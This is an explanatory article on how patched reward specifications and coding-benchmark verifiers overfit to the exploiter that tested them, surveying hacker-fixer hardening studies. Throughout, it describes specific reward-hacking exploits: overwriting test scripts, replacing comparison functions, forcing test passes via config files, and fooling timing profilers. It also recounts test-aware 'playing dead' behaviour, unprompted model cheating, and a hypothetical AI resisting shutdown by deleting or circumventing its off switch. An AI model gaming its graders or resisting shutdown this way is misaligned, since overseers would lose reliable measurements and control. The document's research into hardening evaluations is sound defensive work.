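# Specifications overfitted to one exploiter, and the cycle of patching and retesting

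## Patching a specification until the tester finds nothing

In machine learning, a specification is whatever defines success for an optimizer, such as a reward function, a program that grades answers, a simulated environment or a written set of rules. An optimizer is any process that searches for behaviour with a high score. The most familiar one today is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what earned it a reward. Artificial evolution is an older example. Developers rarely manage to write a specification that matches their intention in every case, so an optimizer can score well without doing what they meant it to do. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a single way of doing it is an exploit.

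GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by artificial evolution, was given a broken sorting routine and tests that checked whether the output was in order. It made the routine return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this among 32 such anecdotes from researchers. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two faults behind results like these: a reward that misstates the goal, as the sorting tests did, and an environment that permits something its builders thought impossible. GenProg also exploited the second kind of fault in another experiment, where a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers and every candidate then received full marks.

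A developer who expects a specification to be exploited can look for exploits first. A common procedure is to let an exploiter (an agent, model or person that searches for exploits) attack the specification, patch the specification to block each exploit found, and repeat until the exploiter finds nothing more. A different optimizer may still be able to exploit the patched specification, in which case the developer has overfitted it to the exploiter that tested it.

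### The cycle and its stopping rule

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for coding tasks. The hacker, a language model, tries to exploit the verifier, the program that checks an agent's work and assigns the reward. It is given the task and told to earn full reward without solving it. It has up to three attempts per round, and later attempts can draw on the record of earlier failures. When an attempt succeeds, a second model, the fixer, reads the record and edits the verifier to block the exploit. A third model then tries to solve the task honestly, because the fixer could otherwise stop every exploit by making the verifier reject everything. The edit stays if the third model passes. Otherwise, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer the record of the failure.

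The hacker then attacks the patched version, and the cycle repeats until all three attempts in a round fail. The task then counts as "robust against the current hacker", a label that rightly limits the claim to that hacker. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the method, which stops either when the hacker finds nothing within its attack budget or when the budget for rounds runs out. In the second case, the loop ends without a round in which the hacker found nothing.

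Developers use the cycle on their own models' training environments, as Xiaomi's team did for the model family described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The team's hack agent retried known exploits while searching for new ones, and each round of cleanup tended to expose further weaknesses. The team repeated the cycle until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. The team also audited the model throughout training, because a model whose behaviour keeps changing may discover shortcuts that the screening missed.

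That precaution seems right, because a search can fail either because no hole remains or because the searcher does not look where the hole is. Under the stopping rule, testing ends in both cases, and there is a particular reason to suspect the second.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A patch blocks an exploit without removing the pressure that led to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes what is likely to happen next. Suppose an optimizer ranks X highest, and its developers add a penalty that they think covers everything like X. The next-best option may then be the one most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

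Yudkowsky imagines an AI system whose goal is human happiness and whose programmers can still edit that goal. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, its options grow to include giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and add a penalty of 100 units of utility whenever the AI administers heroin to humans. The AI then plans to use cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, and the AI starts researching a new happiness drug that isn't listed. After some work, they penalise the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug. It then plans to have an external machine administer heroin, which the penalty doesn't cover because the machine is not the AI.

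The programmers extend the penalty to all machines, and the system plans to pay humans to administer the drugs. They extend it again to all involuntary administration of drugs that produce happiness, with an exception so that the better parts of psychiatric hospitals can stay open. The system then plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalize AIs for persuading people to use drugs, and the system goes back to the garbage. Later it becomes capable enough that nobody can edit it against its will, and it finds a new option, which is to alter human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

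Each patch in this story permanently blocks the plan it targets, and after the last patch the programmers observe only good behaviour. The problem returns because the set of options widens. In Yudkowsky's notation, X₁ is the best attainable outcome under a utility function U₁. The programmers add a penalty P₁ to get U₂, whose optimum at first looks acceptable. After the next expansion of options, the optimum of U₂ moves to X₂, which differs from X₁ by about the minimum needed to evade P₁.

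Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, briefly explains this resemblance in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. The system attempted the bad behaviour because it scored highly, so some similar behaviours probably score highly too. In the happiness story, the patch refers to a drug, but the score depends on a brain state that a great many things can produce.

Lehman and colleagues report a real case of the same pattern. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. The new creatures were still tall, with a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked off and toppled head-first so that the foot swung up. The patch ruled out standing still, but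 being tall still scored better than jumping. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports something similar for language models in simulated regulations, where later loopholes often kept the mechanism of earlier ones while adapting to the wording of the patch.

Yudkowsky expects this cycle only under three conditions. First, the optimizer has to choose by consequences, or at least search in a way that can lead from a blocked option to a similar one that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain has to be rich, with too many options to check. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check the whole board to confirm that no other square does the same job, but nobody can check every way of raising human happiness. Third, the developers must lack an exact definition of success. Chess is much too large to enumerate, but a program can recognise a won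 position exactly, so programmers never face an endless series of patches about which positions are good. Coding tasks are hard to classify under this scheme because a test gives an exact answer, yet software can pass the test and still not work.

Under the entry, Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, objected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, since such a design "looks totally doomed". He thought the problem was a reason to avoid explicit goals altogether, and expected reasonable developers to avoid them. That expectation has proved partly wrong, since developers in 2026 train models to pass explicit graders and patch those graders when the models cheat. However, a grader for coding tasks is a far more modest target than human happiness, and developers combine the patches with other measures.

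### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple solutions will fail to resolve it and just make it reappear elsewhere. The label is a warning against naive fixes and does not mean that the difficulty is unsolvable. The entry traces most alleged cases to two sources.

Staying in operation helps an AI achieve almost any goal. In a hypothetical example, programmers give a self-modifying AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more of its goal while running. The programmers add a penalty of a million points for deleting or obstructing the function, so the AI writes another function that restarts it after a shutdown. When they penalise continued operation after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is technically off.

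The other source is the complexity of what people want. A system that maximises smiles proposes to fix people's lips in place with metal pins. When its programmers redirect it to the brain states that normally produce smiles, it proposes heroin. When they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic modification. Each goal they write is simpler than the intended one, so the two almost never have the same optimum.

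The entry therefore predicts that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. The supporting thought experiments are about systems that search very widely, so they cannot establish how often the prediction holds for the systems people train now, but they do explain why good behaviour since the last patch is weak evidence about how a stronger optimizer would behave.

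Much weaker optimizers can also get past several patches. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs, to learn how they evolve robustness to harmful mutations. He wanted to exclude mutations that made the organisms copy faster, so his system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying, "playing dead" during the test.

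Ofria changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

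Both exploits had relied on behaving differently inside the test and outside it, and the last change removed the separate test. That change is close to a structural fix, one that removes something a whole class of exploits depends on. Ofria reached it only on his third design, even though the organisms had no foresight.

### Learning the intention behind the patches

Armstrong proposes making the optimizer do some of this generalising. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner adds the rule "don't break any white vases". The robot then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner keeps adding rules, eventually including one for black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggests treating the rules as examples and having the robot learn what they are all meant to forbid. Even the rule about white vases takes some learning, since it has to hold at all times, in all places and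 under all lighting.

Beyond easy cases like vases, the hope is that a system given patches such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk" could infer something quite different, like "don't imprison small children". Armstrong left open whether any set of examples is rich enough for that. He also warned that the system might learn "manipulate the human" instead. People add patches when they disapprove of something, so the system could equally well learn to avoid the harm or to manipulate the person who adds the patches.

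One commenter under the post argued that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If a person rewards the system by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" will often be the simplest explanation.

Armstrong had limited confidence in this approach. *Emergency learning*, the post it builds on, offered a related idea as an emergency measure. He thought that idea was safer for preventing extreme actions than for guiding a system through unusual situations, because people can supply many examples of an AI not taking over the world but have little idea what running the world well would mean. He later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post on patches. By 2022 he was working on how concepts break down.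 In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, from that year, he describes how the features people built a goal on can stop making sense in new situations. A rule learned from patches would have the same problem.

### A worked example

An invented example illustrates the weakness of the stopping rule. Honest work on a task scores 10, and the specification has five exploits, A to E. A tester searches for them first, and a second optimizer starts after the developer has patched A, B and C.

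| Strategy | Pays | Tester's chance of finding it, per attempt | Second optimizer's chance, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | – | – |
| A | 100 | 20% | – |
| B | 95 | 10% | – |
| C | 90 | 5% | – |
| D | 88 | 0.1% | 10% |
| E | 85 | 0% | 15% |

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that each finds at most one exploit. After A, B and C are patched, the tester can find only D, with a 0.1% chance per attempt. The probability that it fails thirty times in a row is 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. The developer sees thirty clean attempts and stops. The second optimizer has a 25% chance per attempt, so the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The tester would have had about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts.

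Stopping earlier makes matters worse. Suppose the developer stops once the tester fails three times in a row. With A and B patched and C still open, there is about an 85% chance that the tester's next three attempts all fail. Testing for longer doesn't help much either. The tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding D, and it would never find E. Thirty failed attempts in a row put a statistical bound only on this particular tester's success rate.

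Suppose also that an attempt that finds no exploit ends in honest work. The second optimizer still averages a reward of about 29 on the patched specification, even though the tester's average has dropped from about 41 to about 10, which by itself suggests a complete repair. If the second optimizer learns from reward, its average will rise from 29, because training will make it use the rewarded exploits more often. The best remaining exploit still earns 88, down from 100.

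All of this assumes that the two optimizers search differently. If the second had shared the tester's probabilities, the tester's clean record would have applied to it too. Only experiments can show how much real attackers differ from the testers that came before them.

### Best responses and overfitting

Game theory has a measure for the 88 called exploitability, which is how a strategy performs against its best response, the strategy that does best against it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If v* is the value that optimal play guarantees a player, and b(π) is the best response to that player's strategy π, the strategy falls short by v* − v(π, b(π)). Exploitability is the average of these shortfalls over the players.

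They also observe that once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-player problem, which reinforcement learning can address. A specification is a fixed strategy, so an optimizer that trains on it is learning an approximate best response. In the example, performance was about 10 against the tester, a single fixed opponent, and 88 against a best response.

Poker programs can lose far more to a worst-case opponent than to one another. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined strong entrants to an annual computer competition in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Every match among the top three programs of 2016 was decided by fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. They then built an attacker that consults its opponent's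 strategy and plays a rough best response to it. They found that each of the four programs they tested, including that year's second and third, would lose more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a worst-case opponent. A program that folded every hand would lose 750. The third-placed program was less exploitable than the second-placed one, which had beaten it.

A narrow tester can miss a large weakness. One poker program's strategy allowed for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. An attacker limited to those actions lost 536 units per hand against it, but the same attacker won 2,403 units per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

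An exact best response is infeasible to compute in large games such as no-limit hold'em, which has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. An attacker that wins therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and one that loses gives almost no information. For example, a full best response under the same four-action limit as the attacker that lost 536 units would have won 90. Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it wins, which seems as important for a patched specification as the size of the remaining exploit.

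Hardening a specification against one tester can overfit it, much as a statistical model overfits when it matches the accidents of its sample and does worse on fresh data. The exploits that the tester happens to find correspond to the sample, and patching them corresponds to fitting the model. A held-out attacker, one that played no part in the hardening, serves as fresh data. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs or opponents chosen to make it fail, can overfit in the same way.

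Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar kind of overfitting among agents that learn together. They trained pairs in a laser-tag game several times, changing only the random seed, and then mixed the pairs. Agents that had trained together earned a combined 30.44 points on average. Agents from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%, and on another map the loss reached 71.7%. The loss was about 2% or less in two games where the agents had little need to react to each other. A good record against one counterpart therefore carries over less to others when the outcome depends heavily on that counterpart.

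The analogy with statistics does not extend to how errors are found. A test sample is drawn without regard to where the model is wrong, so it seldom includes a rare error, whereas an optimizer moves towards an error that raises its score. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains how this can happen without any malice on the optimizer's part. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five are each worth −$20, with estimates that are typically off by $100. The estimates are right on average, and a random sample of them would reveal no bias. Yet whoever picks the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about nine times in ten. Searching more options makes the problem worse because it creates more chances for a large overestimate.

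According to the entry, nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions for this effect. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on alignment, gave a case in which it does little harm. If the measured score and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, picking the highest score is still the best way to get a high true value. An imperfect score therefore causes serious damage only if some options have a very high score but a low true value, and the optimizer can reach them.

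## Coding benchmarks: a hacker and a fixer taking turns

Coding benchmarks allow many solutions that score well but have little real value. In a terminal benchmark, a language model carries out a task on a computer's command line, such as configuring a server or repairing a program, and a verifier written for that task tests the result. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,860 of these tasks from five public benchmarks. They told three leading models to pass the tests without doing the work, and did not let them read the verifiers. After more than 40,000 attempts, they ran a second round on the 395 tasks where a model had cheated at least once, and confirmed that 331 were exploitable.

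One task requires a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models got past its verifier in three unrelated ways. They installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the expected ones. A patch against any one of these leaves the other two open. Another task requires rewriting shell scripts to run under a stricter shell, and an agent added a line that reopened each script in the old shell. In 2,243 of the 3,632 recorded exploits, the submission passed every test without any meaningful logic.

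Two later papers by overlapping teams report the same 3,632 exploits but different numbers of exploitable tasks. Zhong and colleagues count 323, or 16%, while Zeng and colleagues count 409, or 22%. Both find 238 in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. The difference is in the Terminal Bench family of benchmarks, where Zhong and colleagues count 85 and Zeng and colleagues count 171.

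The choice of attacker matters much more than the counting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an auditing tool that runs on the coding agent Claude Code and reads a benchmark's source code before attacking. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. One of the nine was Terminal Bench, where Bercovich and colleagues' blind attackers had exploited 14 of 89 tasks. BenchJack looked for flaws in the software that all of a benchmark's tasks share. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a submission can include a nine-line configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass.

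Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark once. The original exploits almost entirely stopped working, so replaying them would have suggested that the patches had succeeded. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench remained highly exploitable. The benchmarks that held up isolated the agent from the grader, and patching the code could not make up for a design that ran both in the same environment. Three rounds of patching cut the share of exploitable tasks to below 10% on four better-designed benchmarks, including two where it fell to zero. BenchJack was both the hacker in those rounds and the final tester, so the zeros are weak evidence that the benchmarks would resist a different attacker.

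Human review can also remove exploits. After community review, 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench changed in version 2.1, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes as having fewer unknown exploits than before.

### Widening the hacker's search

Zhong and colleagues' loop of hacker, fixer and solver can only patch the exploits its hacker finds, so they looked for ways to make the hacker find more without using a stronger model.

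One way is to let the hacker read the verifier's source code. Hackers with this access are called verifier-aware, and those without it are called blind. The two differed on a task from KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for graphics processor programs, called kernels, that compute the same result as a reference program but faster. The score is the reference's running time divided by the submission's, so slowing the reference down also raises the score. A verifier-aware hacker searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do pointless multiplications before each timed run, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A blind hacker could have had the same idea, but none did in 49 attempts on that task.

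Source access changes where the hacker looks. The other addition, a shared pool of defences, lets each verifier benefit from searches on other tasks. All KernelBench tasks at the level studied use the same grading code, so a fix found on one task can protect the rest. Fixers add general patches to the pool, and other tasks' fixers copy them. The final verifier for task 001 contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

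### KernelBench: robust after two iterations

Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, was both hacker and fixer. The held-out attackers, both blind, were Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger Google model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each made 49 attacks without hints and further attacks, each with a description of one of 15 publicly reported exploits. An attack counted as successful if the verifier reported a speedup of at least 12 times. The table gives success rates against the original verifier for task 001 and against the verifier that each version of the loop produced.

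| Version of the verifier | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro, hints | Claude Opus 4.7, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 61% | 62% | 44% |
| Blind hacker, no pool | 20% | 61% | 52% | 44% |
| Blind hacker, with pool | 0% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Verifier-aware hacker, no pool | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Verifier-aware hacker, with pool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

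With a blind hacker and no pool, the loop classified the verifier as robust at iteration 2. That verdict was partly right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose success rate without hints fell from 76% to 20%, but wrong for Opus 4.7, whose rates were the same as with no defence. This is a clear case of overfitting to the exploiter. The two Gemini models' shared developer may explain the difference, since related models may well try similar tricks, but one verifier and two attackers are too few to establish that.

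The stopping rule was also misleading in the other direction. In the full version of the loop, the hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 iterations, so the verifier was never labeled "robust". Yet both held-out attackers had succeeded 0% of the time since iteration 8. Unlike them, the hacker could read the code, so it kept finding holes they had missed.

Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and rescored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. They argue that a blind attacker, which gets no feedback, would submit the same things to every version. That is correct, but it means the test included no attacker that adapted to the patches, as an optimizer that learns from its scores would. Even for blind attackers, no successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The Opus 4.7 failure is more worrying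 because attacks prepared without knowledge of the patches still succeeded at the old rate.

### A verifier that rejected everything

The success rates did not fall steadily. At iteration 2 of the full loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 2% of its attacks without hints. That rate was 61% at iteration 5 and zero at iteration 8.

These figures describe the verifiers after an extra repair. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels, which the task instructions recommended, so the loop did not detect patches that blocked the function. Before that repair, the verifier from iteration 5 stopped every unhinted attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro but also rejected every honest solution. The final version, from iteration 13, had the same fault.

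They corrected this with one more call to the fixer, showing it an honest solution that failed and asking for the smallest change that would let that solution pass. The fixer relaxed two over-strict defences. One had disabled parts of Python that the loading function needs, and the other had run each timed trial in a fresh thread, which broke some legitimate kernels. Applied to iteration 5, the same relaxation brought the pass rate for honest solutions back up to 98%, but Gemini's attacks again succeeded 61% of the time. Applied to iteration 8 or later, it let no attacks through. Most likely, the strict checks had been hiding holes that the loop closed properly only later.

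The full loop's 0% therefore depends on a repair made after the loop finished. The repair was modest, and the fixer had no access to the held-out attacks. But an attack success rate means little without the share of honest solutions that still pass.

### Terminal Bench: a harder case

The same method did less well on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking success without hints fell from 39% to 17% of attempts. For eight known exploits supplied as hints, success fell from 50% to 39%. The pass rate for honest solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%, even though this run used a language model as the solver. In one task about debugging a logistic regression, the fixer blocked faked results by comparing the program's gradients with a reference, but this also rejected honest solutions that had added regularisation, a standard technique.

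Terminal Bench tasks have different verifiers, so the pool could share only general defences, such as those in the common test scripts. The tests also ran in the agent's own container, an isolated environment much like a separate computer. All eight hints exploited this by sabotaging something the tests relied on. The most successful one used a background program that waited for the test script to appear, then overwrote it with one that awarded a pass. It worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% after.

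When the loop's hacker was blind, hardening seems to have made the hinted attacks more successful. Their success rate, measured after a judge model filtered out honest solutions, rose from 43% to 51%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the blind hacker never tried attacks of this kind, so no patch addressed them, and that the patches added new shell commands these attacks could hijack.

Some tasks can't be fixed by patching the verifier. In one, the agent must erase a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

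### Moving the grader out of reach

Zeng and colleagues, several of whom worked on the first study, changed the design before patching anything. Their method runs a task's reference solution in a throwaway container and lists the files it changes. It then copies only the listed files from the agent's container to a fresh one, where the verifier runs. This verifier separation is a structural fix for attacks that tamper with the grader's tools. The first list is deliberately broad, and the fixer can shorten it later.

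GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, then alternated between the roles of hacker and fixer for up to 15 iterations. The hacker read the current verifier throughout. Three stronger models then attacked the resulting verifiers, making three fresh attempts per task in each condition. The verifier-aware attackers could read the patched code and plan around it, so this was a much harder test than rescoring old submissions. An attempt counted as successful only if a judge model confirmed that the attacker had cheated. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

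| Version | Honest solutions | Attacks, no hints | Attacks, hints | Attacks, verifier-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Iteration 0 (separation only) | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Iteration 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Iteration 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| Iteration 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| Iteration 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

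Separation alone produced most of the improvement against blind attackers and nearly all of it against attackers with hints, whose known tricks mostly needed a shared container. It did almost nothing against attackers who could read the verifier. Patching helped more against those attackers, cutting their success rate by 19 points in the first two iterations and 14 in the next thirteen. Blind attackers' success rate hardly changed after iteration 5, so a developer who tested only with them would have concluded that the later iterations were a waste of money, even though they were still removing exploits that an informed attacker could use.

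The other two attackers followed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model from the same family as Luna, ended at 7.8% without hints and 49.3% when verifier-aware. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended at 8.2% and 40.2%. Luna could both solve and exploit all of these tasks, so the rates don't describe Terminal Bench as a whole.

Patching without separation did poorly. After fifteen iterations on the shared container, Opus 5 still had an 82.0% success rate when given hints. This fits the small drop that Zhong and colleagues had found for hinted attacks on similar tasks.

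### Repairing once or repeatedly

A developer could also collect many exploits first and fix them all together. Zeng and colleagues tried this from the same separated starting point, gathering up to 15 successful attacks per task and then making a single repair. Verifier-aware Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts when the repair had to pass the loop's validation checks and 72.5% when it didn't, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Blind success was 24.5% with the checks and 18.6% without them, compared with 12.1% after the loop. However, honest solutions fell to 83.0% without the checks.

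The loop cost about $153 for its 105 launched tasks and the one-off repair cost about $25, so some of the loop's advantage may come from extra computing. Repeated repair should still do better at equal cost, because attacks on the original version can't uncover ways to exploit a patch that hasn't been written yet.

For example, in a task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, the agent must correct how the library works out which inputs affect which outputs in a nested mathematical model. After separation, the grader still copied over the whole project folder, so the hacker replaced the real tests with its own. The fixer then limited the copying to the one file that needed correcting and added the verifier's own tests.

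In its next submission, the hacker overwrote the NumPy function that those tests used to compare results, so that it did nothing. The fixer wrote its own comparison function. The hacker then used Python to inspect the calling code, found that function and overwrote it too, so the fixer wrote the comparisons directly into the tests, leaving no separate function to replace. Further attacks invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests, or made the program exit early. The fixer responded by making the verifier check correctness independently and require every test to run to the end.

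Most of these attacks are closely related. The verifier has to run the submitted code, which can then interfere with the tests, so when a patch blocked one means of interference, the hacker moved to another. The one-off repair had also added new tests but still relied on NumPy's comparison functions. Verifier-aware Opus 5 beat that repair in all three attempts and failed in all three against the final version from the loop, though three attempts are far too few to call that version secure.

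### What a blind hacker leaves behind

Zeng and colleagues also ran their loop with a hacker that couldn't read the verifier. Verifier-aware Opus 5 then succeeded in 91.2% of attempts, only about five points less than with separation alone. Its blind success rate was 26.8% after two iterations and 25.8% after fifteen, so the extra iterations made no measurable difference. This run cost about a third as much as the full loop, presumably because the blind hacker soon stopped finding new exploits and many tasks ended early.

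So patching against a blind hacker gave poor protection even against blind attackers, who succeeded about twice as often as they did after the full loop. This agrees with the KernelBench result for Opus 4.7, and it comes from fresh attacks on many different verifiers. A weak hacker is a bad model of a strong attacker, even when neither can see the verifier.

More effective patching can also harm honest users, as in the earlier study. Zeng and colleagues guard against this with three checks. A reviewing model rejects patches that change what the task requires, the patched verifier must accept a collection of known honest solutions, and a new solver must succeed without help. Without these checks, the rate of honest solutions fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. The rate of verifier-aware attacks also fell, from 63.1% to 57.5%, so a developer watching only the attack rate would have taken the change for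 progress.

The new solver can catch errors that the stored solutions miss. In an image classification task, a patch accepted all 11 stored solutions, but a fresh honest solution failed because it needed a file that the patch had removed from the transfer list. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer restored the file while keeping the new defence.

### Two KernelBench results that look contradictory

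Zeng and colleagues also applied their method to KernelBench. Both their study and the first one tested blind attacks with and without hints, and in those conditions hardening reduced Opus 5's success rate to 0%, as it had for Opus 4.7. Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1% of verifier-aware attempts after hardening, but the first study never tested a verifier-aware attacker.

Even the matching zeros are not directly comparable. The first study scored fixed submissions against the verifier for one task, while the second made fresh attacks on 53 tasks. The studies used different models for hardening and different generations of Opus as attackers. The hints came from public reports in one study and from preliminary hardening runs in the other. The later study also measured running time from outside the submitted program. Before any hardening, Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind success rate was 76% in the first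 study and 51% in the second.

Separation alone isn't enough on KernelBench, because the verifier has to run the submitted kernel to time it. In task 048, which asks for a faster way to average a large array, the hacker first overwrote the stored reference answers with zeros and returned zeros. After one patch it copied the stored answers, and after another it altered the reference program. The fixer then gave the submission fewer privileges and put the reference in a protected location.

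Next, the hacker returned correct results when the verifier was checking them and zeros during timed runs. The fixer had the verifier check the output of every timed run. Those runs all used the same input, so the hacker computed the answer once and returned the saved copy each time. The fixer then supplied new input for every run. Three more attacks failed, and the loop stopped with the label "robust".

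Five accepted patches had made cheating harder, but the profiler still timed only the graphics processor. Opus 5 exploited this by moving the calculation to the computer's main processor and giving the graphics processor only trivial work, so the profiler reported a huge speedup.

### Models that nobody told to cheat

One round of hardening looks far more effective in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026). Four simple defences together cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. The first defence removed files that gave away answers, the second randomised file names or added codes that later steps had to carry forward, the third verified intermediate steps, and the fourth put the grader behind stricter boundaries. The most effective defence on its own only cut the rate to 3.8%.

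The attackers were 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, instructed only to complete the task. They were not told to cheat, and they had no chance to study the defences and try again. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log, but it found an index file that listed them and copied it. With that file gone, the same model extracted the identifiers from the log, whereas an attacker told to cheat would have looked for another shortcut.

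The 0.8% therefore measures how often models cheat once the obvious opportunities are gone, which a user running an ordinary benchmark may want to know. It is weak evidence about a model in training, where reward would reinforce any exploit that worked. Thaman also detects cheating with fixed rules based on known kinds of exploit, so the count could miss new kinds. When the tasks were more difficult but offered the same exploits, o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from zero to 1.2%. Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening unless evaluations keep developing alongside the models.

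### Can weak models harden verifiers for stronger ones?

Both hacker-fixer studies argue that patching against a weak hacker can protect against a stronger one. Zhong and colleagues reason that a weak hacker can make up for lower ability with better information. It can read code that the later attacker has to guess at, and the pool gives it the results of searches on other tasks. A patch that removes a vulnerability works no matter how the attacker would have found it. Zeng and colleagues add that developers can keep the same weak model and run more iterations. The idea is attractive because developers preparing an environment today will seldom have access to the model that exploits it next year.

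The evidence mostly supports them for blind attackers. With separation and a verifier-aware hacker, blind success fell for all three stronger models on Terminal Bench and SETA, and fell to between zero and 2% on KernelBench. But the weak hacker's advantage was its information, and that advantage disappears when the strong attacker has the same information. Verifier-aware Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts on Terminal Bench, 74.2% on SETA and 81.1% on KernelBench.

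How much this matters depends on what real optimizers can learn about their graders. Zhong and colleagues expect them to be blind, since an agent in training or evaluation normally sees only the task and its working environment. This seems too optimistic, because BenchJack worked from public benchmark repositories, and a model in training repeatedly finds out which attempts earned a reward, so it can learn a grader's weaknesses without seeing its code. Real optimizers probably fall between the two kinds of attacker. Neither study trained a model against its hardened verifiers, and Zeng and colleagues leave that for future work.

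Zhong and colleagues also suggest that a hacker of the same generation as the agent will tend to find the same exploits. They recommend the loop for developers who use a related model as the hacker and update it regularly. The KernelBench results in the table give some support for using a related model, though the relationship mattered much less with source access.

The remaining successes are also concentrated in a minority of tasks. After hardening, blind Opus 5 beat 18 of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks at least once in three attempts, and on those 18 it succeeded about two times in three. A developer who expects only blind attackers could test with a strong held-out one and drop the tasks it beats. Dropping the tasks that a verifier-aware Opus 5 beats would leave 29 tasks.

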